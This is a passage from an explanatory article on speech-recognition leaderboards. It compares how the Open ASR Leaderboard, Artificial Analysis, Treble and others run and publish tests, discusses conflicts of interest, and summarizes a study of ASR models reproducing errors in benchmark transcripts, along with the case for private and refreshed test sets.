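The Open ASR Leaderboard grew out of ESB, the 2022 benchmark that supplies its short-form test files. ESB's participants ran their own systems. Contributors to the Open ASR Leaderboard do too, but its maintainers then run the systems again, which protects against mistakes in the contributors' tests.

On SpeechColab, developers contribute systems in containers, others contribute test sets, and users can run any system on any test set. This makes it easier to try a system on new recordings, although the published ranking is out of date.

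Artificial Analysis's staff choose the systems and call the services themselves instead of relying on submitted scripts, so a provider has less influence over how its own system runs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports that the model took first place on Artificial Analysis's index for recorded audio on 22 September 2026, with a WER of 1.7%, compared with 4.7% for StepFun's previous model. The error rate fell by nearly two thirds, which the article describes as almost tripling accuracy. If accuracy is 100% minus WER, it rose only from 95.3% to 98.3%.

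Nobody outside Artificial Analysis can fully recompute a score on its index, because the index includes private recordings. Outsiders can test a system on the public recordings with the corrected transcripts, but they have to trust the firm for the results on the private ones.

To enter a model in Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard*, a newer leaderboard for distant microphones, a developer only has to paste the model's Hugging Face name into a form. After a moderator approves the request, Treble's program loads the model and tests it on hidden recordings, using the same type of GPU for every entry. Contributors normally don't write any evaluation code, which removes one opportunity to favor a model. However, the program may run an unusual model badly, and outsiders can't find such a mistake by repeating the test because they don't have the recordings.

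The Danish leaderboard is the easiest to check later because its maintainers publish every system's transcripts. Other people can still recalculate a commercial service's score after the provider has replaced the model.

A project at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań (AMU) focuses mostly on data. Its *Benchmark Intended Grouping of Open Speech* (BIGOS) brings existing Polish speech datasets together in one format, and the Polish ASR Leaderboard uses this collection. AMU calls it the largest unified collection of open Polish speech datasets. Researchers can test a new Polish model on these datasets without first writing code to read each one, which makes independent comparisons easier even for people who never submit a model to the leaderboard.

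| Leaderboard | Who runs the systems | What is public | What an outsider can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ASR Leaderboard | The contributor, then the maintainers | Scripts, scoring code and the recordings behind the default average in May 2026 | Tests of open models, and new tests of services |
| ESB | The participants | Test recordings, some under restrictive licenses | Tests of systems whose developers released them |
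| SpeechColab | Du and colleagues for the published results, and any user after that | Containers and scoring code | Tests of open models, and new tests of services |
| Artificial Analysis | Its own staff | Method and corrected transcripts | Tests on the public recordings |
| Danish leaderboard | The maintainers | Transcripts and a rescoring script | Rescoring of all 27 systems |
| Treble's far-field leaderboard | Treble | Scores | Nothing without Treble, because the recordings are hidden |

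Whoever tests a commercial service has to pay for it unless the provider gives free credits. Artificial Analysis pays for the tests in its own index, while SpeechColab users need their own account with the provider. On the Open ASR Leaderboard, the contributor's test and the maintainers' rerun each require a full set of API calls. Treble tests models from Hugging Face's website, so it has no commercial service to pay for.

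The hidden recordings used by Artificial Analysis and Treble are a better safeguard against developers training their models on public test recordings, while the published Danish transcripts are a better safeguard against mistakes by the evaluator. An evaluator could get much of both benefits by publishing transcripts for its public test sets and only the scores for its private ones.

### Conflicts of interest

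Some of the people who built the Open ASR Leaderboard work for NVIDIA, including three of the nine who wrote Srivastav and colleagues' paper. NVIDIA had 18 entries in March 2026, more than any other organization, and Hugging Face had five. Two of the paper's other authors did the work at Hugging Face but are now at OpenAI, which had eight entries, and Mistral AI, which had three.

The connection is closer than a shared employer. NVIDIA (2026) credits Piotr Żelasko, one of the three, as a co-author of its October announcement of a new transcription model, Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe. The test data for the multilingual track is in an account belonging to Nithin Rao Koluguri, another of the three. NVIDIA also uses the results in its marketing; *Now We're Talking* advertises Canary 1B v2 as the top open model on Hugging Face's multilingual leaderboard. By March 2026, at least four open models were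 ahead of it.

The published results show no sign of manipulation. NVIDIA's best model ranked fourth on short clips and behind four commercial services on long recordings. The scripts and scoring code are public, so rigged scores would be easy to detect and disprove.

The choice of rules is harder to audit than the count. The people who run a leaderboard decide which datasets to include, which spelling differences to ignore and which scores to average. Each decision can be reasonable and still help some models more than others. For example, the lack of number normalization on the multilingual track may help or hurt NVIDIA's Canary 1B v2 against Whisper large-v3, which has a similar score. The rule comes from OpenAI's normalizer, so there is no reason to think NVIDIA's staff chose it to help their own model, but they would have less reason to question it if it did.

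Excluding everyone who builds speech models would have drawbacks too. NVIDIA's engineers know how to run NeMo models correctly, and a leaderboard might run those models badly without their help. A better rule would let developers write the scripts for their own models but leave the choice of test sets and normalization to people who have no models on the leaderboard. Publishing each maintainer's employer and each rule change would also help.

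*AI Leaderboards Are Underserving the Global South*, a position paper about India, argues that AI leaderboards lack independent governance, conflict-of-interest policies and a way to change their metrics. Good regional benchmarks already exist, such as IndicSUPERB and LAHAJA for India, but nothing obliges the large leaderboards to include them. According to the paper, commercial pressure gets failures fixed when they affect paying customers in richer countries, but users elsewhere don't have the same influence.

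The Open ASR Leaderboard has since responded to part of this criticism. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, by Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, describes new test sets for Indian English and Hindi. The recordings come from 4,888 speakers in hundreds of Indian districts and are labelled with each speaker's region, age, education and type of phone. For Hindi, the maintainers changed the metric to accept several legitimate spellings of a word and different ways of writing words borrowed from English, which ordinary WER would count as errors. Bezzam later announced the addition of Egyptian and Nigerian English.

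These additions depended on organizations that offered suitable data. The Indian sets came from a partnership with Voice Arena, Liva AI staff co-wrote the announcement about Egyptian and Nigerian English, and Besimple AI built Voice Code Bench. In May, Hugging Face announced test sets from two other data companies. Wei Chu, a researcher at Olewave, pointed out in a comment on the announcement that both companies sell training data to speech recognition developers. He added that good open datasets get overlooked because their creators don't have sales teams. A maintainer replied that anyone can propose a dataset through the repository and that the default average excludes the two companies' recordings.

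That open route is useful, but the maintainers still decide what to accept. They have shown some willingness to examine their own benchmark. One of them, Eric Bezzam, co-authored *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, 2026), a study of models that fit public tests too closely.

### Missing and unverified entries

A leaderboard ranks only the systems that someone has entered. In a comment on the November 2025 article by Srivastav and colleagues, a reader asked why the leaderboard had no models from China. One of the authors replied that the omission was unintentional and that most entries come from the community. By March 2026, the leaderboard had two models from Alibaba Cloud and one from Z.ai. Alibaba's Qwen3 ASR 1.7B tied for fifth place on short English clips, so a buyer who relied on the earlier list would have missed one of the best open models.

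The March list has no entry from Amazon or Deepgram, so a buyer can't use it to compare those companies' services with ElevenLabs' or Zoom's.

Developers can also choose which of their models to enter. A company has little reason to submit a weak model, although someone else may do so if the model is open. The confirmation step lets developers correct a faulty run, but it could add to this problem if they may also withdraw after seeing a poor result, because some of the worst scores would then never appear. A rule that the maintainers publish every completed test would prevent this.

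Models missing from a track can also mislead readers. In November 2025, Srivastav and colleagues called Whisper large-v3 the best open model for long recordings. A comment by one of the authors shows that NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 was on the main leaderboard by then but not yet on the long-form track. In March, Parakeet had a WER of 10.7% on long recordings, compared with 11.2% for Whisper, and was about 15 times as fast. Whisper's first place in November therefore depended partly on which models were on the track, although the addition of CORAAL may have affected the order of the two.

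A second ranking has less reliable scores. While developers wait for the maintainers to test their model, Hugging Face lets them add their own results to the model's page in a small text file. The model then appears in a ranking on the dataset's page. Hugging Face marks this ranking as unverified, but the label may be missing from a screenshot or press release. The ranking can list results obtained with different settings or a different normalizer beside results that followed the official procedure.

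Self-reported scores are still useful because they let a small team publish a result immediately, and other users can see which model the score refers to and try to repeat it. A buyer should treat these scores like a vendor's own comparison until the maintainers have rerun the test. Anyone who cites a "Hugging Face" score should say which of the two rankings it comes from.

### One rank for many uses

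A system's default rank on short English clips depends on the mixture of speech in the average. In March 2026, LibriSpeech's two audiobook sets made up a quarter of that average, two sets of financial speech made up another quarter, and meetings made up an eighth. A company that transcribes meetings has no reason to prefer this mixture. The long-form average gave three hours of TED talks the same weight as 159 hours of interviews.

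Ranks differ even more between tracks. Meta's Omnilingual ASR LLM 7B v2, which covers 1,676 languages, ranked 53rd on short English clips. On the multilingual track, it had an average WER of 4.39%, ahead of Whisper large-v3 and all of NVIDIA's models in the published table.

An average over languages also hides differences between them. Cohere's Transcribe had a lower average WER than Whisper large-v3 across the five European languages (3.83% against 4.81%), but in Portuguese Whisper had the lower WER (4.96% against 5.60%). A broadcaster in Lisbon that chose Transcribe for its average would probably get less accurate transcripts than with Whisper.

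Speed can matter more than any of these gaps. NVIDIA's Parakeet CTC 1.1B ranked 34th on short English clips, with a WER of 7.40%. Whisper large-v3 had nearly the same WER, 7.44%, but Parakeet was 19 times as fast. That speed may make Parakeet a very good choice for an archive with thousands of hours of English recordings.

Users can adapt the ranking to some of these needs by sorting it by speed or by the score on a single dataset. Since May 2026, they have also been able to choose which datasets enter the average, and a column shows how many places each model gains or loses as a result. Since December, they have been able to sort the English results by how often a system preserves exact values such as account numbers, as Zhong and Bezzam recommend for voice applications that act on what people say.

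A ranking for a whole country may still be too broad. Bezzam and colleagues report that models with almost the same overall WER on the new Indian English recordings differed substantially depending on the speakers' region. A bank with customers mainly in one part of India should therefore look at the results for that region, or test a few leading systems on its own calls.

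## Models fitted to public benchmarks and the use of private test sets

Rerunning a test can confirm a score, but it doesn't show that the score predicts accuracy on other recordings. The reference transcript for the VoxPopuli clip mentioned earlier omits the speaker's "Thank you", so a model that drops those words gets a lower WER than one that includes them. Rerunning the test may well produce the same ranking each time, even though that ranking favors the less accurate transcript.

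The result on a single clip like this could be chance, but a model that does the same thing throughout a test set has probably learned something about the test.

### Contamination and benchmark optimization

Test-set contamination is the presence of test recordings or their transcripts in a model's training data. Benchmark optimization, which developers also call "benchmaxxing", is a gain in score that comes from learning a benchmark's peculiarities rather than from better transcription in general. Either can occur without the other. A model trained on billions of sentences may learn nothing useful from a single test transcript among them. A model can also learn a benchmark's peculiarities from the training recordings published with the test set, without being trained on any test recordings.

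Test transcripts can contaminate a recognizer even without the audio. Many recent recognizers combine an audio encoder with a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text. LibriSpeech consists of public-domain books read aloud, so the training data of a language model trained on old books may unintentionally include many of the reference transcripts word for word. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech Is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that test transcripts had leaked into the language models inside such recognizers. According to Lebryk and colleagues, the measured effect on WER was relatively small. This is plausible because clear audio leaves little doubt about most words, so prior exposure to the text helps only with the unclear ones.

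Developers used to fit their systems to benchmarks by hand. Gandhi and colleagues created ESB in 2022 because many systems needed separate tuning for each dataset, such as dataset-specific rules for filtering audio or removing punctuation, and could fail on other data as a result. ESB and the Open ASR Leaderboard instead score all datasets by one procedure. Lebryk and colleagues argue that the fitting now happens inside the models. A large model can learn the conventions of several benchmarks and switch between them based on how a recording sounds.

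### The Hume AI study: errors in the references

In August 2026, Lebryk and colleagues at Hume AI, which sells voice AI, published tests of 11 widely used open models on VoxPopuli and LibriSpeech. They looked for places where the audio does not support the wording of the reference transcript, and counted how often each model matched the reference anyway.

Their first test uses mistakes in VoxPopuli's references. To find these without listening to every clip, they chose four models whose output closely matches the sounds in the audio: Kimi-Audio, Qwen3-ASR 0.6B, Voxtral Mini and Moonshine Streaming. If all four disagreed with the reference in the same way, the researchers counted the disagreement as a reference error. This flagged 1,113 errors in 745 clips, the basis for the 40% estimate mentioned earlier. In 586 cases the reference had a wrong word, in 441 it left out something the speaker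 said, and in 86 it added something. In the part of the data that human annotators checked, they had marked 93% of the flagged errors.

The table shows how many of these errors each model reproduced. The second column uses only errors that people marked, and the third uses new recordings of the European Parliament from June 2026, after the training of all 11 models had ended:

| Model | VoxPopuli, errors flagged by models | VoxPopuli, errors marked by people | New recordings |
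|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 52% | 12% |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 23% | 41% | 15% |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21% | 42% | 12% |
| Boson AI Higgs Audio v3 | 21% | 39% | 17% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 38% | 19% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18% | 38% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9% | 19% | 9% |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Mistral AI Voxtral Mini | 4% | 9% | 13% |
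| Kimi-Audio 7B | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 8% | 7% |

The six models at the top of the table also have the six lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, from 5.4% to 5.8%. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10% of the flagged errors.

Using four models to find the errors could have biased the result in their favor, so Lebryk and colleagues scored each of the four only on errors that the other three had flagged. Whisper, which was not one of the four, has the lowest rate, and the top six are in almost the same order when ranked by the errors that people marked. The division into two groups is therefore probably real.

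The flagged errors affect about 3% of the reference words. The top six models reproduced 22% of these errors on average, compared with 5% for the other five. By a rough calculation that counts each error once, this difference lowers the top six models' WER on VoxPopuli by about 0.5 points, or about 0.9 points using the rates for errors marked by people. The two groups are at least 0.7 points apart, so reproducing reference errors could account for most of the gap. Averaged over eight test sets, the advantage shrinks to about 0.1 points, which is still enough to change the order of the leading systems in March 2026.

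### Silenced numbers and matching spellings

In the second test, Lebryk and colleagues silenced a number wherever it occurred in a clip, along with 120 milliseconds on either side, and checked whether the model still wrote it. They chose numbers because the rest of a sentence seldom reveals them. On LibriSpeech, models recovered the exact number in up to about 40% of cases.

Lebryk's article about the study includes a VoxPopuli clip about a draft budget in which the year is silenced. One of the 11 models still wrote "2011". The reference transcript for the same clip also contains an error. The speaker says "one thousand six hundred amendments", but the reference has "more than 1 amendments", and four models also wrote "1" or "one". Neither the audio nor ordinary English explains this output, since the phrase is ungrammatical.

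Some silenced numbers are easy to guess. "The Second World War ended in" probably needs no audio at all. To allow for this, Lebryk and colleagues calculate what they call the audio lift:

λ(*r*) = [log *p*(*r* | *x*) − log *p*(*r* | *x*₀)] / (number of characters in *r*)

Here *r* is the silenced number, *x* is the clip with only the number silenced, and *x*₀ is the clip with everything silenced. In both cases the model also receives the surrounding words as text. A positive value means the rest of the audio made the correct number more likely.

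For Cohere's model, the average lift was 1.52 on the real recordings. That would make the correct four-digit year e^(4 × 1.52), or more than 400, times as likely as with complete silence. When a standard synthetic voice read the same sentences, the lift was 0.54, which would make the year about 9 times as likely. Because the words were the same, the difference must come from the sound of the recording. Whisper's lift rose from 0.70 to 1.01 with the same synthetic voice, so poor synthetic speech doesn't explain the drop in Cohere's.

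When the researchers kept only the 62 of 92 VoxPopuli numbers that were hardest to guess, the share that Cohere's model recovered rose from 27% to 36%, so guessable numbers didn't account for the recoveries. But the samples are small, and the evidence from this test is mixed. The rate for Cohere's model fell from 18.5% on VoxPopuli to 7.4% on the new parliamentary recordings, while the rates for Canary Qwen and Granite rose slightly, from 5.1% to 6.2%.

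The third test uses words with two spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli's references always have "Mr" and LibriSpeech's have "Mister". Within LibriSpeech, some references have the older form "any one" and others "anyone". For each model, Lebryk and colleagues calculate how often it matches the reference for each of the two spellings and report the lower figure as the switch rate. If a model matches the reference in 90% of the clips with "any one" and 70% of the clips with "anyone", its switch rate is 70%. A model that always uses the same spelling has a rate of 0%, and one that chooses at random should have about 50%.

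Eight of the 11 models had a switch rate above 50% for "any one" and "anyone". For "Mr" and "Mister", six were significantly above 50%, and some reached about 90%. The "any one" result is weaker evidence of benchmark optimization than it looks, because the language of an older book may suggest the older spelling, and a good human transcriber might make the same choice. The "Mr" result is harder to justify, since a listener can't hear which spelling a benchmark uses.

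### Cloned voices and added audio

To find out what triggers the behavior, Lebryk and colleagues had synthetic voices read the words that the VoxPopuli speakers had said. Some voices were clones of speakers in the test set, some were clones of speakers from the new parliamentary recordings, and some were unconnected to the parliament. The researchers kept a synthetic clip only if at least one of the 11 models transcribed it perfectly, which excluded garbled speech.

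The models behaved roughly the same on clones of test speakers as on the original recordings, but many followed the audio more closely with the other voices. In Lebryk's article, for a clip that begins "Thank you, Mr President", six of the 11 models left out "Thank you" on the real recording. Five did so on a clone of the same speaker, one on a clone of a new parliamentary speaker, and none on a voice unconnected with the parliament.

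The models can detect the words they leave out. When the researchers cut clips that began with "Thank you" down to the opening words, Cohere's model transcribed the phrase in 94% of them, compared with 0% of the full clips. Phi-4 also left the phrase out of every English transcript, but included it in 61% of its Spanish translations of the same audio.

Lebryk and colleagues also changed the audio around a reference error. They kept only the disputed words and one word on either side, or left the clip whole and added eight seconds of ordinary conversation at the end. In a third version, they changed the model itself. They had measured how its internal activity differs when VoxPopuli audio follows a recording instead of other speech, and they removed that pattern from one layer. The table shows the share of flagged errors that the six models reproduced:

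| Model | Full clip | Disputed words only | Conversation added | Pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 23% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21% | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Higgs Audio v3 | 21% | 12% | 3% | – |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 9% | 5% | 20% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 18% | 8% | 6% | 1% |

Five of the six models almost stopped copying the references' mistakes when conversation was added after the speaker had finished, even though this shouldn't change the transcript of the earlier words. Adding eight seconds of VoxPopuli audio to clones of the new speakers raised the rate of copying by 4 to 10 points for the same five models. Neither addition had much effect on Granite, the sixth model.

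Removing the internal pattern raised WER against the original references but lowered it by 25 to 40% against the corrected ones. The models had become more accurate, but they would have ranked lower on a leaderboard that uses the original references.

Background noise stopped the behavior in some models but not others. With moderate noise, the rate fell from 22% to 3% for Canary Qwen but stayed at 29% for Cohere's model. Some newer benchmarks consist of older test recordings with added noise or echo, and a model fitted to the original recordings can keep its advantage on them.

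The new parliamentary recordings are the most realistic control because they contain real speech and the researchers prepared them in the same way as VoxPopuli. Their reference transcripts contain the same kinds of mistakes, such as missing courtesies. On average, the top six models reproduced 22% of the errors on VoxPopuli and 14% on the new recordings, while the other five reproduced 5% and 11%. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 4. Phi-4 is an exception, with 19% on both. It may have learned how parliamentary transcripts usually look, while the others learned something more specific to VoxPopuli.

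### How models acquire the behavior

These controls establish that several models respond to the sound of a benchmark and that this response can override words they can recognize, but not how the models learned it. Lebryk and colleagues suggest leaked test data, memorization, and developers choosing model versions by benchmark score as possible causes, but they can't tell which is responsible.

Overlap between training and test speakers doesn't explain the behavior. In the version of VoxPopuli on Hugging Face, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the models with high rates reproduced 22% of the errors for these speakers and 26% for the others.

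A model might learn to drop "Thank you" from ordinary training on VoxPopuli's public training set, if those transcripts leave it out too. That would not be contamination, and many developers would see nothing wrong with it. Such training is a less convincing explanation for the silenced numbers, because learning a transcription habit wouldn't help a model identify a missing year.

The amount of training data may also matter. Most of the models with high rates were trained on less than 1 million hours of audio, while Qwen3-ASR was trained on 40 million. A benchmark's training set makes up a larger share of a small collection, so the model may learn its patterns more strongly. This is only a correlation among a few models, and developers often disclose little about their data. Lebryk and colleagues ask them to disclose more.

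Hume AI has a commercial interest in the subject. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) present the company's benchmark for voice AI and argue that established clean-speech tests miss failures that matter in real use. Hume also runs a speech recognition leaderboard. Its scores are not directly comparable with Hugging Face's because the recordings differ, although Hume says they are because it uses the same scoring rules. However, none of the 11 models in the study is Hume's, and the company has published its code. Eric Bezzam is also a named author of the article, although its findings reflect poorly on the public test sets of the leaderboard he maintains.

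The study did not include any commercial services, so it doesn't show whether they are better or worse than the open models. Outsiders couldn't measure a service's audio lift or change its internal activity, but the tests with reference errors, silenced numbers and spellings need only transcripts. Google's Chirp 2 would be worth testing this way because its WER rose when Artificial Analysis corrected the VoxPopuli references. The WER of a service fitted to the original references would also rise.

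### The leaderboard's private test sets

The Open ASR Leaderboard now has a "Benchmark fitting" tab. According to Lebryk's article, it shows how often each model reproduces VoxPopuli's reference errors and how well the model matches the spelling of each public dataset. The scripts and the models' unedited transcripts are public, so anyone can recalculate these figures. A buyer comparing two models with nearly equal WERs can use the tab to see whether one of them ranks where it does partly because it reproduces reference errors.

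The maintainers had already added private test sets on 6 May 2026. Two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI, supplied 11 sets with about 30 hours of English in total:

| Supplier | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Appen | Australian, Canadian, Indian and American, 5.4 h | Indian and American, 4.7 h |
| DataoceanAI | American and British, 4.9 h | American and British, 14.8 h |

The maintainers run each submitted model on these sets themselves. Hugging Face publishes only five averages: one overall, one each for read speech and conversation, and one each for American and other accents. It withholds scores on individual sets so that developers can't use them to target one supplier or accent. The default ranking doesn't count the private sets, but users can include them. The Egyptian and Nigerian English recordings that Bezzam announced in November cover accents missing from the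 first 11 sets.

Appen (2026) reports that when users included the private data in May, IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B, which led the public ranking with an average WER of 5.33%, dropped from first to second. Zoom Scribe v1 rose to first, with an average of 6.24%. Appen says Zoom had been fourth, but Appen's list of the public top five puts Canary Qwen fourth and doesn't include Zoom, so Zoom's starting position is uncertain.

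The private data enters the combined average as two extra columns, one for read speech and one for conversation. If the other eight columns are the public sets from March, when Zoom averaged 5.47%, its mean on the two private columns must be

(10 × 6.24 − 8 × 5.47) / 2 = 9.3%

This is close to Zoom's 9.12% on the private tab, where the average weights the two suppliers equally. The private recordings are therefore much harder for Zoom than the public ones, but they make up only a fifth of the combined score.

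Appen interprets the changes in rank as a sign that some models' public scores overstate how well they generalize. That may be true, but a change in rank isn't enough to show it. The private sets contain more conversation and a different mix of accents, and a model could do relatively badly on Australian English without having been fitted to LibriSpeech. As explained earlier, adding any test set can also reorder systems whose scores are this close.

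Qwen3-ASR 1.7B led the private tab in May with a WER of 8.46%, followed by AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro with 8.81% and then Zoom. This agrees with Hume's finding that a smaller version of Qwen3-ASR copied few reference errors. But Granite, which copied many, lost only one place in the combined ranking, so its public lead can't have come mainly from copied mistakes.

### Objections to private test sets

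As with Artificial Analysis' private recordings, outsiders can't rerun the test, try another normalizer, or look for faults in the references. VoxPopuli's errors were found because anyone can listen to the recordings. If Appen's transcripts contain similar errors, only the company and the maintainers can find them. Hugging Face reports that it developed tools to detect poor audio and mismatched transcripts before adding the sets, but had not yet described those tools.

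Appen says it scores transcripts automatically, sends those below a quality threshold to human editors, and has senior auditors review them all. If the first drafts come from a speech recognizer, some of its tendencies may carry over into the references, which would give similar models an advantage. Publishing the transcripts would let others check for this, but it would also end the secrecy that makes the test sets useful.

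Wei Chu objected that both suppliers also sell training data. Hugging Face acknowledges that models trained on this data could have an advantage. It has asked both companies not to give the test recordings to their customers, but models could also benefit from similar recordings made by the same company under the same instructions. The maintainers also use more than one supplier to balance out such advantages.

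Appen also claims that a model trained on its data "gains no edge on evaluation sets from other providers". Even if that is correct, the model keeps its advantage on Appen's own sets, which make up half the private average. In May, Zoom was 0.66 points behind Qwen3-ASR on that average. An Appen customer could close a gap of that size by lowering its WER on Appen's recordings by about 1.3 points, without improving on DataoceanAI's.

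A separate score for each supplier would reveal such an advantage, because the model would do unusually well on one half of the data. Hugging Face withholds these scores to keep developers from exploiting them. Publishing them would be better for readers who worry that the suppliers' customers have this advantage, and developers would still learn little about any one accent from two supplier averages.

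Testing a commercial service also exposes the private recordings to its provider. The maintainers can run an open model on their own machine, so its developer never receives the recordings, but to test a service they have to upload the audio. AssemblyAI and Zoom appear on the private tab, so both companies have presumably received it. Appen's description of the recordings as "kept off-limits from model developers" therefore can't be literally true for services. The companies didn't get the reference transcripts, but a provider that kept the audio could pay people to transcribe it. There is no evidence that either company did this, and a contract could forbid it.

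A provider could also recognize a test from the account that sends it or from the recordings themselves. The maintainers could make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts, spreading the requests over time and mixing in other audio. They could also replace the recordings regularly, since a set offers less protection once a provider has processed it.

### New public recordings as an alternative

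Public test sets can be replaced regularly rather than kept for ten years. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* describes how SPEC, an industry group that tests computer processors, released different sets of test programs every year with the support of most major companies. Speech recognition test sets could be updated the same way with new recordings. Lebryk and colleagues have shown that this is practical by collecting parliamentary speeches from June 2026 and audiobooks by 14 readers who had only recently begun to record.

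An open model can't have learned from recordings made after its release. If the recordings are public, anyone can check their dates, rerun the test and report errors in the reference transcripts, but outsiders can't do this with a private test set. Commercial services can change their models without notice, so tests of these services should take place within a few days of the recordings' publication.

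The protection doesn't last long, because once the recordings are public, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. Zhong and Bezzam describe the recordings, scoring code and judge model of Voice Code Bench as public, which makes the test easy to repeat but leaves it open to the same problem as VoxPopuli. Testers also have to run all the current systems on every new edition, and scores from different years are not comparable unless some systems are run on both tests. Each edition also needs good reference transcripts, which cost money. The new parliamentary transcripts, for example, already had VoxPopuli's characteristic errors when the researchers collected them.

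New recordings from an old source may also be too similar to the old ones. Phi-4 copied as many reference errors in the 2026 speeches as in VoxPopuli, so a yearly edition of VoxPopuli would not have exposed the problem. Lebryk and colleagues recommend separating training and test data by date, speaker or other characteristics rather than splitting one collection at random, and would prefer developers to report their main results on fully private sets.

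For most purposes, dated public sets seem the better basis for a ranking, with private sets as a check. If a model leads on the public recordings but falls far behind on the private ones, readers have a reason to look at its "Benchmark fitting" scores. An evaluator could also publish each private set when a new one replaces it, along with the transcripts from every system, so that outsiders could check the old scores.

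The Indian English and Hindi recordings that Bezzam and colleagues added to the leaderboard have a public part and a private part from the same project, with no speaker in both. Outsiders can rerun the public part, and a model fitted to it should do noticeably worse on the private part. Because the speakers differ, one part may be harder than the other, so it is more useful to compare the gap between a model's two scores with the same gap for other models.
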